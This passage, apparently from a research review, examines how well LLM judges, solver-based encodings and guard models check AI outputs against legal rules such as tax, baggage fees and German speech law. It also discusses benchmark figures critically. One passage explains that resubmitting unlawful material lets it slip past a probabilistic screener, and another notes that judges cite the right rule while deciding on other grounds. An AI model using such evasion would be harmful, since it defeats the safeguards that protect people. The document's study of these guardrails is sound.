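| Follow-up, direct answer | 54.3 | 86.3 | 70.0 |
| Follow-up, with search tools | 69.2 | 88.9 | 74.8 |

If the newer figures are right, GPT-5.1 does better on all three groups by simply answering than it did by writing Prolog, and the case for throwaway programs loses two of its three wins. (The follow-up left out housing law.)

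Chance can't explain the gap, because the original intervals for direct answers end at about 29 for the tax bills and 38 for the baggage fees, far below the follow-up's 54 and 86. A change in the reasoning setting doesn't easily explain it either. The follow-up ran GPT-5.1 with reasoning effort set to none, which should lower scores if it has any effect. A different prompt or different code for reading the answers could explain the gap, but the paper doesn't discuss it.

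The two papers give identical direct scores for Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-Coder-480B on all four groups they share, so the researchers probably carried these scores over and reran only the commercial models. Kimi K2's scores match too, except that 0.9% on baggage fees has become 9.0%, which looks like a misplaced decimal point. GPT-5.2's score rose from 25.8 to 59.7 on the tax claims but fell from 29.9% to 2.5% on baggage fees. The 2.5% matches its original score for writing Prolog without examples, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

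Nobody reran the Prolog programs under the follow-up's conditions, and whatever raised the scores for direct answers might also have raised the programs' scores. Until somebody reruns them, the benchmark can't show whether a throwaway program makes a strong model more accurate.

### The same tax cases with a ready-made encoding

*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) comes closer to a fair comparison because it tests throwaway programs and a reused encoding on the same 100 tax bills. The cases fall under nine sections of the US tax code, and an answer counts as correct only if it is right to the nearest dollar. People wrote the reused encoding of the nine sections in Prolog, so the model only had to translate the facts of each new case, with the five most similar solved cases as a guide.

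GPT-5's results were as follows. The last column leaves out the cases in which it gave no answer.

| GPT-5 on 100 tax bills | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Errors among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 76 | 24 | 0 | 24.0% |
| Direct answer twice, accepted only if both agree | 73 | 9 | 18 | 11.0% |
| New Prolog program for each case | 53 | 13 | 34 | 19.7% |
| Hand-written encoding, reused | 86 | 9 | 5 | 9.5% |

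The throwaway programs made fewer mistakes than direct answers, but only because a third of them produced no result. Asking GPT-5 each question twice and keeping only the answers that matched gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than the programs did, without a solver. But the older o3 improved from 56 correct answers to 75 when it wrote its own programs.

The reused encoding worked best for both GPT-5 and o3, which got 81 right with it. GPT-4.1, a model without extended reasoning, went from 48 right to 87. Jurayj and colleagues suggest that translating facts in the style of an example is simpler than calculating a tax bill, and that long reasoning may even interfere. With the hand-written encoding, DeepSeek's reasoning model got only 40 right, compared with 78 for DeepSeek's ordinary chat model.

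They also assigned a cost to each outcome, as in the cost formula for screeners: $270 for a case that goes to a professional, the full excess for an overstated bill, and a 20% penalty on a seriously understated one. GPT-5's direct answers cost an average of $299 per case, more than sending every case to a professional. Asking twice reduced the average to $219, though the estimates for both kinds of direct answer are uncertain by roughly their own size. The throwaway programs averaged only $123 because their mistakes, though more numerous, were cheaper. With the hand-written encoding, the average was about $16.

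Three features of the test favour the encoding. The test's makers had edited the tax sections to remove ambiguity, so there was little for an encoder to misread. When the model used the encoding, it saw solved cases that it didn't see when it answered directly. The answer key was also calculated with a formal encoding of the rules, so a misreading of the tax code in that encoding would have counted as correct. Bae's warning about graders and programs that share a reading applies here. The 86% therefore measures how well GPT-5 translates facts when the rules are correct by definition.

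### How Amazon's service checks an answer

Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks service also reuses its encoding, but a language model writes the first version. In the process An and colleagues describe, the first two steps happen once for each policy and the rest happen for each answer.

1. The service cuts the policy into passages. A language model turns each passage into variables, such as isLowSeason, and rules that connect them. If the result contains a formal error, the model gets it back to repair. The service then merges variables that seem to mean the same thing.
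2. People can correct the encoding. They can read the rules in a stylised form of English, run test questions, or look through automatic warnings about contradictions and unused variables.
3. When a chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the question and answer into premises and a conclusion. "Since you have at least $50, you can enter the park" becomes a premise about the visitor's money and a conclusion that entry is allowed.
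4. A solver compares the translations. Its confidence in a translated claim is the share of the three that imply it. By default the service demands all three, and otherwise reports that the translation is ambiguous.
5. The solver tests the claim against the encoded policy.

Let M be the encoded policy, P the premises and C the conclusion, and let ⊨ mean that whatever is on the left guarantees what is on the right. The main results are

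```
Impossible:   M ⊨ ¬P
Invalid:      M ∧ P ⊨ ¬C
Valid:        M ∧ P ⊨ C
Satisfiable:  neither C nor ¬C follows
```

The service clears only a "Valid" answer. For a "Satisfiable" answer, it returns one scenario in which the answer is true and one in which it is false.

A solver can catch errors that LLM judges miss because it doesn't skip combinations of discounts and credits that look unpromising. The pensioner at the park gate can afford to get in only by using credits, but the chatbot said the money wasn't enough, and two Claude models acting as judges agreed. Both correctly calculated the ordinary price as $35.75. They then dismissed the credits without calculating the price with them, because using credits reduces the pensioner's discount from 40% to 25%.

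### Ten wrong clearances against thirty

An and colleagues compared the service with LLM judges on 563 question-and-answer pairs, 377 of them correct. They made most of the incorrect pairs by altering correct answers, for instance by deleting a necessary condition or changing a yes to a no. Each checker judged every pair three times, making 1,689 decisions. Nobody had corrected the encodings by hand. The LLM judges used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

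| Checker | Wrong clearances | Correct answers cleared | Share of correct answers cleared | Errors among cleared answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's service, three translations must agree | 10 | 169 | 14.9% | 5.6% |
| Amazon's service, one translation | 27 | 317 | 28.0% | 7.8% |
| LLM judge, three verdicts must agree | 30 | 366 | 32.4% | 7.6% |
| LLM judge, one verdict | 35 | 400 | 35.4% | 8.0% |
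| LLM judge, one verdict, extended thinking | 49 | 622 | 55.0% | 7.3% |

At its default setting, the service wrongly cleared 10 answers, while the panel of three LLM verdicts wrongly cleared 30. But the service also held back 197 more correct answers than the panel (366 compared with 169), or about ten for each wrong clearance it avoided. This trade-off is worthwhile for a company only if a wrong clearance harms it more than about ten times as much as holding back a correct answer.

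The service clears fewer wrong answers than the LLM panel mostly because it clears fewer answers overall. It cleared 179, and 10 of them were wrong. If a company kept a random 179 of the 396 answers that the panel cleared, about 14 would be wrong. The error rates among cleared answers, 5.6% for the service and 7.6% for the panel, are close enough that chance could account for the gap.

The table also suggests that the service's caution depends on requiring three translations to agree, not on the logic alone. With a single translation, its results were similar to the LLM panel's, with 27 wrong clearances and a slightly smaller share of correct answers cleared. Requiring agreement cut the wrong clearances to 10, but reduced the LLM judge's only from 35 to 30. This is some evidence that disagreements between formal translations expose mistakes that repeated verdicts don't.

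About a third of the answers in this test were incorrect, which would be a very poor rate for a real chatbot. If 50 answers in every 1,000 were incorrect and the checkers performed as they did in the test, the service would let through about one incorrect answer and the LLM panel about three. The service would hold back 857 of the 1,000 answers and the panel 690. A busy customer service desk couldn't use either checker without some way to handle the answers held back.

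A guardrail for harmful requests shows the same trade-off. *PL-Guard* (2026) has a language model estimate facts about a request and the chatbot's response, and combines them using rules with probabilities attached. With this guardrail, the chatbot complied with far fewer unsafe requests than it did with an LLM judge, but it refused more acceptable ones.

### Why refusing everything scores 100%

An and colleagues put most weight on a measure they call soundness:

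```
soundness = 1 − wrong clearances ÷ all decisions
```

The service wrongly cleared an answer in 10 of 1,689 decisions, for a score of 99.4%. The LLM panel scored 98.2%, so only the service met Amazon's target of 99%. The score counts only wrong clearances, so a checker that refused every answer would score 100%. LINC, an older system that also uses a solver, reached 99.9% by clearing just 6.6% of the correct answers. It gave no verdict in 696 of the 1,689 decisions.

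A checker can also score high on soundness without catching any errors. If only one answer in 100 is incorrect, a checker that clears every answer has a soundness of 99%, which meets Amazon's target. The same checker would score 67% in this test because many more of the answers are incorrect.

The researchers acknowledge that a checker can raise its soundness score by abstaining, and they also report the share of correct answers it clears. They say they chose soundness because their customers want to know how likely any given request is to end in a wrong clearance. That is reasonable to ask, but that likelihood depends as much on how good the chatbot is as on the checker.

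### Sending answers back for revision

Amazon responds to the low clearance rate by arguing that a language model can use the solver's feedback to revise an answer that was held back and try again. Across the policies of six businesses, the share of answers that the service marked as valid rose from 9% to 46% after three rounds of revision.

Each round of revision gives an incorrect answer another chance to be cleared. An and colleagues have a small test of this, using 14 questions from their main dataset that had no answer in the source text, so a checker should never have cleared an answer to them. After up to ten revisions, Amazon's service had cleared one of the 14, a panel of three LLM verdicts nine, and a single LLM judge all 14. The single judge was the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. This is stronger evidence for the solver than the main comparison, because an answer that keeps changing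 until a judge accepts it may simply become more persuasive, which doesn't help with a proof.

Human corrections also affected the results. The researchers wrote 62 tests for Ryanair's refund policy, 44 of them with correct answers, and ran them before and after a person revised the encoding.

| Ryanair's refund policy | Correct answers cleared | Wrong clearances |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic encoding | 11 of 44 | 2 of 18 |
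| After human corrections | 20 of 44 | 0 of 18 |

The corrected encoding cleared nearly twice as many correct answers and no incorrect ones. But the test included only 18 incorrect answers, and a checker that lets 15% of incorrect answers through would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of catching all 18. The reviewers had also used some of the tests while making their corrections, and kept only about a third of the tests separate. The study covers one policy and has no LLM judge for comparison. It does show that even a corrected encoding can leave more than half of the correct answers uncleared.

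Encoded rules can also help an LLM judge without a solver, by making it a little stricter. When the researchers gave the panel the encoded rules instead of the original document, its wrong clearances fell from 26 to 18 and its correct ones from 304 to 259.

### Baggage, tax and basketball

The results that most favour solvers come from Nair and colleagues. In their system, a language model fills in a list of facts and a solver applies rules that Claude Opus 4.7 encoded in advance. They tested it with four open models on 300 baggage cases, 300 tax cases and 216 basketball cases, which involve spotting trades and signings that break the NBA's salary rules. The table shows each model's share of correct answers with the solver, alongside the better of its two scores when it read the policy and answered by itself.

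| Model | Baggage: alone / with solver | Tax: alone / with solver | Basketball: alone / with solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.38 / 1.00 | 0.10 / 0.31 | 0.25 / 0.48 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 0.07 / 0.94 | 0.07 / 0.31 | 0.39 / 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.07 / 0.97 | 0.03 / 0.31 | 0.32 / 0.49 |
| Granite-4.1 8B | 0.01 / 0.61 | 0.00 / 0.31 | 0.32 / 0.36 |

The solver is more accurate in every comparison here, though it brought no consistent gain on a fourth policy, about workplace conduct. It also handled rewording much better. The researchers rewrote each question in six ways, for example by making it wordier or angrier. On the tax cases, the models alone answered none of the reworded questions correctly, while with the solver their accuracy stayed between 0.24 and 0.29.

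All four models score exactly 0.31 in the tax column. They also match at each level of difficulty, with 0.58 on the easiest cases, 0.28 on the middle ones and 0.07 on the hardest. The models differ widely in ability, and Granite is a fraction of the size of the others, so they are unlikely to make the same number of mistakes in finding the facts. But they all use Claude Opus 4.7's encoding of the tax rules. The most likely explanation is that this encoding gives wrong results in about two-thirds of the cases, whichever model supplies the facts. Nair and colleagues say that some of their encodings have known gaps.

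A better model for fact extraction would therefore not raise the tax score, though an afternoon spent correcting the encoding might raise it a lot. This is a bad sign for a company that plans to have a model encode a statute and then use the encoding without reviewing it, because an error in the encoding would make the solver produce the same wrong answer every time, along with a proof that it is correct.

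The baggage encoding seems to be complete, since GPT-OSS got every case right. The remaining mistakes come from facts that the models recorded incorrectly. Granite recorded a flight from Wuhan to Portland as a domestic US route, so the solver calculated a total of $2,249 instead of $2,314. In a tax case, Granite copied gross receipts of $29,314 as $29,114, and the final result was off by $1,956.

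The scores for the models alone deserve less trust. Their replies averaged between 25 and 67 tokens (a token is a short word or part of a word), and 28 tokens is too few to work through a tax return. If those counts include the models' working, the test shows how badly models do when they have to answer almost immediately. The follow-up to DeonticBench gives an idea of how much more working could help. Its baggage cases also come from the RuleArena benchmark, and GPT-5.1 answered 86% of the hard ones correctly without a solver, while the best of the four open models answered 38% of an ordinary selection correctly.

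### How much the newest models change

The models in these tests are mostly from 2025 or earlier. DeonticBench used GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, Jurayj and colleagues tested models up to GPT-5, and Amazon's judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the IBM test, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the encodings, but much weaker models did the judging. Frontier models have improved a great deal since then. A company would most want to see a current model compared with a reused encoding that a lawyer has checked, and none of these tests makes that comparison.

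The most recent evidence comes from *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, October 2026). The paper's system turns a policy into a program of ordinary Python code and narrow yes-or-no questions. Small, cheap models answer the questions, and the code counts, compares and combines the answers. For section 86a, the questions might be whether the picture shows a swastika and whether the request mentions a classroom.

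To build each program, a strong language model writes a first version, and other models generate cases in which it is likely to depart from the policy. The first model revises the program to handle those cases, and the cycle repeats. On four tasks, such as deciding when a chatbot should transfer a customer to a person, the finished programs had the highest average accuracy of the automated methods tested. They were about as accurate as frontier reasoning models that read the policy directly, at a fraction of the cost, and their verdicts varied much less between runs.

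"Comparable" is a more modest result than the IBM table might suggest, and it fits the GPT-5 tax results, where asking the model twice already removed most of the mistakes. Compared with a strong judge that has room to reason, encoded rules may give cheaper and more consistent verdicts, but not many more correct ones. A program built this way is also limited in how far it can surpass an LLM judge, because people label only a small initial set of cases. For the invented cases, a strong language model reads the whole policy and decides the right verdict, so if it misreads a clause, the program learns the misreading.

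## Do LLM judges apply the rule they are given?

An accuracy score can't show whether an LLM judge applies the rule in its prompt, because the judge may reach the right verdict from surface features of the case or from law it learned in training. Several studies from 2026 therefore kept the case the same, changed the rule, and counted how many verdicts changed.

### Deleting, swapping and reversing the rule

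Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verdict Without the Rule*, tested five open models on cases from 20 sets of rules, including the GDPR, the AI Act, American health privacy law and Reddit's content policy. Each model judged up to 200 cases per set and answered with a single word, "compliant" or "non-compliant". It then judged the same cases again after each of three changes:

- *Deletion* removes the rule from the prompt.
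- A *swap* replaces it with a rule from another set, so a GDPR case might come with a rule about crypto-assets.
- *Reversal* turns "must" and "shall" into "must not" and "shall not", in rules that contain those words.

| Model | Accuracy with the right rule | Accuracy with no rule | Verdicts changed by deletion | Verdicts changed by swap | Verdicts changed by reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 90.3% | 90.7% | 5.2% | 11.8% | 13.5% |
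| Llama 3.1 8B | 91.9% | 91.4% | 6.4% | 7.9% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.9% | 87.5% | 6.1% | 9.5% | 8.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 90.3% | 91.6% | 7.6% | 10.3% | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 50.0% | 1.4% | 1.5% | 0.9% |

On average, about 7% of verdicts changed. Two of the models were slightly more accurate with no rule at all.

When a rule was deleted, an unchanged verdict wasn't necessarily a mistake, because the model still had to say in one word whether the case complied, and repeating its earlier answer was as reasonable as any other response. Reversing the rule is a harder test. A company that must delete customer data after 90 days and has kept it for 400 has broken the rule, but if it must *not* delete the data, it has done nothing wrong. A judge that applied the reversed rules would change its verdict in many such cases, but none of the models did so more than 13.5% of the time.

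### Cases in which the rule mattered

The models may not have needed the rule in most of these cases, and may use it when they do need it. To check this, Sadhu and colleagues selected the cases where deleting the rule had turned a right verdict into a wrong one. There were 94 to 187 such cases for each general-purpose model, about 2–5% of its total, and 49 for Llama Guard. Swapping the rule in these cases changed 73–78% of the general-purpose models' verdicts and all of Llama Guard's.

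The researchers conclude that models track the rule closely when it decides the outcome. The control shows that the models don't simply ignore that part of the prompt, but it is weaker evidence than those percentages suggest. It uses only cases in which one change to the rule had already flipped the verdict, so it will include some borderline cases in which any change might have flipped it.

The models also tended to give one verdict in these cases before the swap and the other after it. Pairing the before and after verdicts at random would therefore produce a change in 67–72% of cases for the general-purpose models and 100% for Llama Guard. Only Llama 3.1 8B clearly exceeded its chance rate, changing its verdict in 78% of cases compared with 67% expected at random. Reversing the rule changed only 33–52% of the general-purpose models' verdicts in these cases, where the rule should have affected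 them most.

### Violations that sound bad

The prompts included only the first 300 characters of each rule, which is two or three sentences. If the relevant clause came later, it was missing from the prompt, so failing to apply it doesn't show that the model ignored it. The five models were also fairly small or old, with at most 70 billion parameters, and none was a closed frontier model.

Another problem is that the wording of the cases gives away the answer. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), an earlier paper by the same group, examined this collection using a program that only counted words and saw no rule. Given one violation and one lawful case at random, the program rated the violation as worse about 93% of the time. A measure of positive and negative tone, derived from film reviews, did so about 91% of the time. Most of the violations sound bad, so a model can score well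 without knowing what the GDPR requires. The group found similar shortcuts in four of the seven public compliance tests it examined.

With other material, verdicts depended more on the rule. Sadhu and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B whether non-disclosure agreements contained particular obligations. When they changed the obligation, 32% of its verdicts changed. Its accuracy was 79%, so its verdicts weren't just random.

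### One bank balance, two rules

A better test makes the verdict depend on the rule and the case together. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* uses 200 sets of four cases written for the study. In one set, an invented bank applies simplified customer checks to a dormant account that holds $2,500. The rule allows this only below a balance limit, which differs for retail and institutional accounts.

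| Limits in the rule | Retail account | Institutional account |
|---|---|---|
| Retail $1,000, institutional $5,000 | Violation | Compliant |
| Retail $5,000, institutional $1,000 | Compliant | Violation |

Each rule leads to each verdict once, and so does each account, so a judge that uses only the rule or only the account can do no better than chance. A judge gets credit for a set only if all four verdicts are right, which would happen by chance one time in 16.

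Llama 3.1 8B got none of the 200 sets completely right when it answered immediately. When it reasoned step by step, it got about 74% of a sample of 40 sets right. So even a small, old model can apply a short numerical rule if it can reason before answering, and the low sensitivity in *Verdict Without the Rule* may be due in large part to the one-word answers. But a statute like section 86a also has exceptions and vague terms, which these rules mostly lack.

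Reasoning didn't fully solve the problem for other open models. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) had seven of these models reason before each verdict and name the legal authority they relied on. The researchers then changed the authority but kept the facts the same. For example, a model might first decide whether prison staff violated a prisoner's right to private life by reading his medical letters, and then whether the same act violated the ban on torture.

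The models named the correct authority in 67–100% of their answers, but their verdicts followed it less reliably. In a task about contract clauses, the change should have reversed the verdict in twelve cases, but each of the six models reversed it in six to eight. These numbers are small, but they weaken OpenAI's argument that developers can see how a judge interprets a policy by reading its reasoning, because a judge can cite section 86a correctly and still reach its verdict some other way.

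### Guard models and legal rules

Llama Guard's score of 51% says little about what guard models can do. The model is designed to check for one of its own 14 content categories, such as violent crime, but Sadhu and colleagues gave it a legal rule instead. It then labelled about 98% of the cases compliant, which produced a score near 50% because roughly half of the cases were compliant.

Latent Policy Guard (LPG) is a fairer test because its developers designed it to read custom policies. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, it flagged 182 of 200 violations drawn from sets like the one about the bank. When the researchers replaced the violated rule with its counterpart, which made the same conduct lawful, LPG changed only 7% of its verdicts. It located the relevant rule in a list of policies 91–95% of the time.

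Developers can also train a guard model on the law. Dou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this in *FinGuard*, using 3,120 Chinese financial regulatory documents. A language model extracted what the documents prohibit, and other models generated hundreds of thousands of example questions and answers to train a small guard model. Three financial experts labelled 1,020 test pairs, each with a question and a chatbot's answer. The table below gives F1 scores for detecting violations, with an added row for a program that flags everything.

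| Detector | Users' questions | Chatbot's answers |
|---|---|---|
| FinGuard | 90.2 | 85.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.3 | 64.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 23.9 | 28.9 |
| Flag everything | 84.3 | 47.2 |

The results for answers are more impressive than those for questions, and they matter more for screening outputs. Nearly three-quarters of the questions were violations, so flagging every question would have beaten GPT-5.1.

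To adapt FinGuard to new rules, the researchers trained it further on examples it generated from ten unfamiliar policy documents. Its F1 score on 100 new questions rose from 68.4 to 93.6. Because all 100 questions were violations, these scores mean it caught 88 of them, up from 52. The test couldn't show whether it also started blocking more lawful questions. The experiment didn't change the rules in the prompt, so it's unclear how much FinGuard relies on them. A company that must retrain its judge after each amendment loses one of the main advantages of keeping the law in a prompt.

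### The same output under two countries' laws

A judge that relies on the surface features of a case will tend to give the same verdict on the same output whichever country's law is in the prompt. It might correctly block a swastika poster in Munich and then wrongly block it in Ohio too. This is an inference from the studies above, none of which tested a judge on the same output under two countries' laws.

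An experiment with American state law suggests the opposite. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a case that other researchers had put to 61 US federal judges. In the case, a driver has injured a friend in a car accident, and the friend's pain and suffering are worth $750,000. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska law has no cap. A court in Wyoming must apply the law of the state where the accident happened, while one in South Dakota must apply the law of the state with the closest connection to the case, here the state where both people live.

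| Accident | Both people live in | Wyoming court applies | South Dakota court applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kansas | Nebraska | Kansas law (cap) | Nebraska law (no cap) |
| Nebraska | Kansas | Nebraska law (no cap) | Kansas law (cap) |

A judge that considered only the accident and the people involved would give the same answer in both courts and be right half the time. The human judges followed the law in 52% of cases, though Posner and Saran note that some may have used the discretion that South Dakota's looser standard allows. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro followed the law in every case. Only older models without extended reasoning did worse than the human judges, and the difference was small.

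This is strong evidence that a good reasoning model can decide a case by the governing law. But the experiment makes that law hard to overlook, because its materials include a brief from each side arguing about which state's law applies, along with the cases and statutes the briefs cite. A screener gets only a poster and perhaps a statute, with no opposing argument.

A direct test of the inference about borders could work like this:

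1. Lawyers collect outputs that are lawful in one country and unlawful in another. Each country has to be the stricter one in half of the cases, so that a judge can't succeed by treating Germany as strict and the United States as lenient.
2. The judge sees each output twice, once with each country's rule in full, and nothing else in the prompt changes.
3. The researchers repeat the test with invented amendments. A judge that recalls German law from its training might pass the ordinary version, but it will miss an exception that somebody made up last week.
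4. The judge gets credit only if its verdicts are right under both laws.

*CrossLex* (2026) tests models on the same facts under the laws of China, California and Germany, such as a 16-year-old buying a paid online membership. In one task, the model has to pick the right combination of conclusions for the different legal systems. The questions concern areas such as contract and family law, so somebody would still have to write a version about AI outputs.

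### Verdicts that change when the rule doesn't

An LLM judge can also change its verdict just because the question is worded differently. In an American insurance case, the question was whether "landscaping" covered installing an in-ground trampoline. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, put 138 insurance disputes of this kind to 15 models, wording each question nine ways. One wording asked whether the contractor was covered, another asked whether he was *not* covered, and others asked whether the model agreed with a statement about the coverage.

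The models gave the same answer to all nine wordings in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. GPT-4, the most consistent, gave the same answer to at least eight wordings in about half of the disputes. Some of the wordings would confuse a person, such as "do you disagree" followed by a negative statement. But even without the four most troublesome wordings, the other five all got the same answer only a third of the time. The researchers deliberately chose models with little training beyond the basics and took each model's answer from the first word it was likely to produce, so the result is weak evidence about a modern LLM judge that reasons before answering.

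Even if a company always uses the same wording, the verdict may vary. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, took 500 questions from appeals on which federal judges had split two to one. They asked each question 20 times in identical words, with the models' randomness setting at zero. Claude 3.5 gave both answers at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. A legal expert read some of the contradictory answers and found no unsound analysis. The models had weighed the arguments differently, as the judges had.

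Newer reasoning models also change their answers between runs. Mazza and Levi, whose SCOPE system compiles a policy into a program, ran one of their tasks five times. GPT-5.5 changed its answer at least once on 37% of the samples and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 26%. The compiled programs, which ran on two cheaper models, did so on 5–7%. The task was to work out which tiles on a financial dashboard a user was referring to, so the results provide little direct evidence about law. An answer could include several tiles, so a yes-or-no verdict might change less often. The cheaper models also ran with reasoning switched off, which may account for some of their stability.

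Such variation means that users can get unlawful material past a screener by resubmitting it. If a judge clears a certain unlawful poster one time in ten, a user who submits it five times has a 41% chance of getting it through at least once (1 − 0.9⁵).

### Better prompts, panels and stronger models

To make LLM judges pay more attention to the rule, Sadhu and colleagues tried a prompt that supplied the full rule and made each model copy out the most relevant clause before giving its verdict. No model's accuracy improved significantly, and Qwen's fell by 2.8 percentage points on the cases that had seemed least sensitive to the rule. There was little room for improvement on those cases, however, since the two Llama models with reported figures were already right about 92% of the time. The researchers also didn't repeat the swaps with the new prompt, so the verdicts might have followed the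 rule more closely without becoming more accurate. The bank example suggests that giving a model room to reason helps more than telling it to quote the rule.

Another fix is to ask the judge several times and take the majority verdict. If a judge returns one verdict 70% of the time, a majority of five runs will return it about 84% of the time. Using different models could also help, because Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found that most of the instability was specific to individual models. Only 24 of the 500 questions were unstable for all three models.

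A consistent verdict can still be wrong. The three models agreed with one another on 70–79% of those questions, but with the courts on only 46–54%. Agreement among models may also hide real doubt about the law. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners and 26 language models graded the same answers to a Thai bar exam. Where the grading regulation left a point open, the examiners split two to one, while 22 of the models more or less sided with the majority. A company that refers a case to a lawyer only when its models disagree would miss most such doubts.

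On other questions, models from different companies can give nearly opposite answers. *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* reports an experiment on whether five AI systems would recommend breaking a contract when a better offer comes along and the other party can be fully compensated. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking it every time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9% of the time. The models were giving advice, and either answer may be defensible, but the gap suggests that a company could get different verdicts under the same rule if it switched models.

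Stronger models are probably the most promising way to get LLM judges to apply the rules they are given. GPT-5's perfect record in the accident case supports this, though GPT-5.5's inconsistent answers about dashboard tiles count somewhat against it. The most worrying results, from the tests with swapped and reversed rules, come from open models well behind the best models of late 2026. A company can run a similar test itself on the model it uses, by deleting the teaching exception from its copy of section 86a and checking whether the judge starts blocking history worksheets.

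## Vague legal terms and the finding of facts

A solver always applies its rule, whereas an LLM judge may not, but the solver applies it to whatever facts it receives, even if they are wrong. The logic of section 86a is simple: a ban, a few exceptions and a ranking. Deciding whether a given poster serves teaching or art is harder, and in a hybrid screener a language model does this before the solver starts.

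Suppose somebody in Munich asks for a swastika poster "for an exhibition about propaganda". The solver allows the poster if the model records `art` as true and blocks it if the model records `art` as false. Both verdicts come with a valid proof, but neither proof establishes whether the exhibition exists or whether the poster would be art if it did.

### Six facts, each right 95% of the time

A screener might need six facts to apply section 86a: whether the picture shows a banned symbol, whether someone will disseminate it in Germany, whether it is for teaching, whether it is for art, whether it is for news reporting, and whether it shows obvious opposition to what the symbol stands for. If a model gets each fact right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all six right in about 74% of cases (0.95⁶ ≈ 0.735).

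The verdict can be right more often than that, because some facts don't affect it. A poster of a cat is lawful whether or not the model classifies it as art. How much this helps depends on the output.

| Output | Facts that are true | Chance of the right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Swastika poster for a street in Munich | symbol, germany | 73.5% |
| Swastika poster for a history class in Hamburg | symbol, germany, teaching | 96.1% |
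| Cat poster for a street in Munich | germany | 96.1% |
| Cat poster for a street in Ohio | none | 99.8% |

The solver blocks a poster only if the model records the symbol and the country as true and all four exceptions as false, so a single mistake is enough to clear the unlawful poster. It blocks the Hamburg poster only if the model misses the teaching purpose and gets everything else right (0.05 × 0.95⁵ ≈ 3.9%). When an offence has many conditions and exceptions, then, most mistakes about facts lead to wrong clearances. Overall accuracy would barely reveal this, because few requests involve swastikas.

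Errors are unlikely to be independent. If the model mistakes a sincere piece of propaganda for satire, it may get both `art` and `obvious_opposition` wrong. If errors in the six facts always fell on the same posters, all six facts would be right for 95% of posters. If no two errors ever fell on the same poster, that figure would be 70%. Errors that occur together affect fewer verdicts, but they are harder to notice because the wrong facts are consistent with one another.

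The facts aren't equally hard either. Suppose the model gets each of five facts right 99% of the time and `art` only 75% of the time. It then gets all six right in about 71% of cases, and perfecting the other five would raise that only to 75%. The 75% figure assumes that there is a correct answer about art, which Hart would deny for some posters.

### Rules with hardly any logic in them

Nair and colleagues also tested their hybrid system on 300 workplace situations, using simple rules from a personnel policy, such as a ban on working under the influence of drugs or alcohol. The four models classified 93–97% of the situations correctly with the solver and 95–96% without it. The solver raised the accuracy of two models by one percentage point and lowered that of the other two by two or three points, a difference of at most nine situations. On baggage fees, the same solver had raised accuracy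 by as much as 90 points.

The solver also no longer protected against rewording. On reworded descriptions, accuracy was 90–94% with the solver and 93–95% without it. The hybrid used about twice as many tokens because the list of facts was longer than the policy.

One of the errors would matter a good deal in speech law. A message reminded staff that using vape pens before meetings breaks the rules. Granite, the smallest model, detected the mention of vaping but not the writer's disapproval, so the system labelled the reminder unsafe. A model that made the same error with pictures would block the punks' crossed-out swastikas.

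Every model was right at least 93% of the time, so these situations were probably not very vague, and no method could do much better than another. The results are good evidence that a solver adds nothing when a rule has one condition. German speech offences provide a test of harder terms.

### Incitement to hatred, element by element

Section 130(1) of the German Criminal Code punishes inciting hatred or calling for violence against certain groups in a way suited to disturbing the public peace. von Cossel (2026), in *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping*, broke the offence into elements. Simplified, the first variant is

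```
offence = (incites_hatred ∨ calls_for_violence)
          ∧ could_disturb_peace ∧ protected_target
```

A language model answers yes or no for each element of the offence, with a short summary of the case law on that element in its prompt, and a program combines the answers. One of von Cossel's examples is a post saying that ethnic Germans deserve to be wiped out. The post meets two of the three requirements, because it calls for violence and Germans are a protected group. But Germans are also the majority in Germany and don't face a realistic threat of exclusion, so on von Cossel's reading the post isn't suited to disturbing the peace. The offence requires all three elements, so the post is cleared.

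He compared the program with two prompts that asked the model for a direct verdict. The long prompt contained the same definitions and told the model to go through the elements in order. The short prompt only named the offence. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of flagged posts that were punishable, and the second is the percentage of punishable posts that the system flagged.

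| Model | Separate elements | Long prompt | Short prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 86 / 89 | 49 / 69 | 35 / 89 |
| GPT-4o | 83 / 84 | 34 / 99 | 37 / 91 |
| o1 | 80 / 82 | 36 / 100 | 34 / 100 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 48 / 91 | 37 / 93 | 28 / 100 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 75 / 50 | 37 / 94 | 34 / 95 |
| GPT-5 mini | 73 / 14 | 29 / 100 | 33 / 97 |

These rates imply that about 80 of the 868 posts were punishable. Mistral Large missed about nine of them with either method, but it wrongly flagged about 130 lawful posts with the short prompt and about 12 with the separate elements, so the separate elements were clearly better. With o1, the separate elements led to about 140 fewer wrong blocks than the direct verdict but about 14 more wrong clearances, so a company should prefer the direct verdict if a wrong clearance harms it more than ten times as much as a wrong block.

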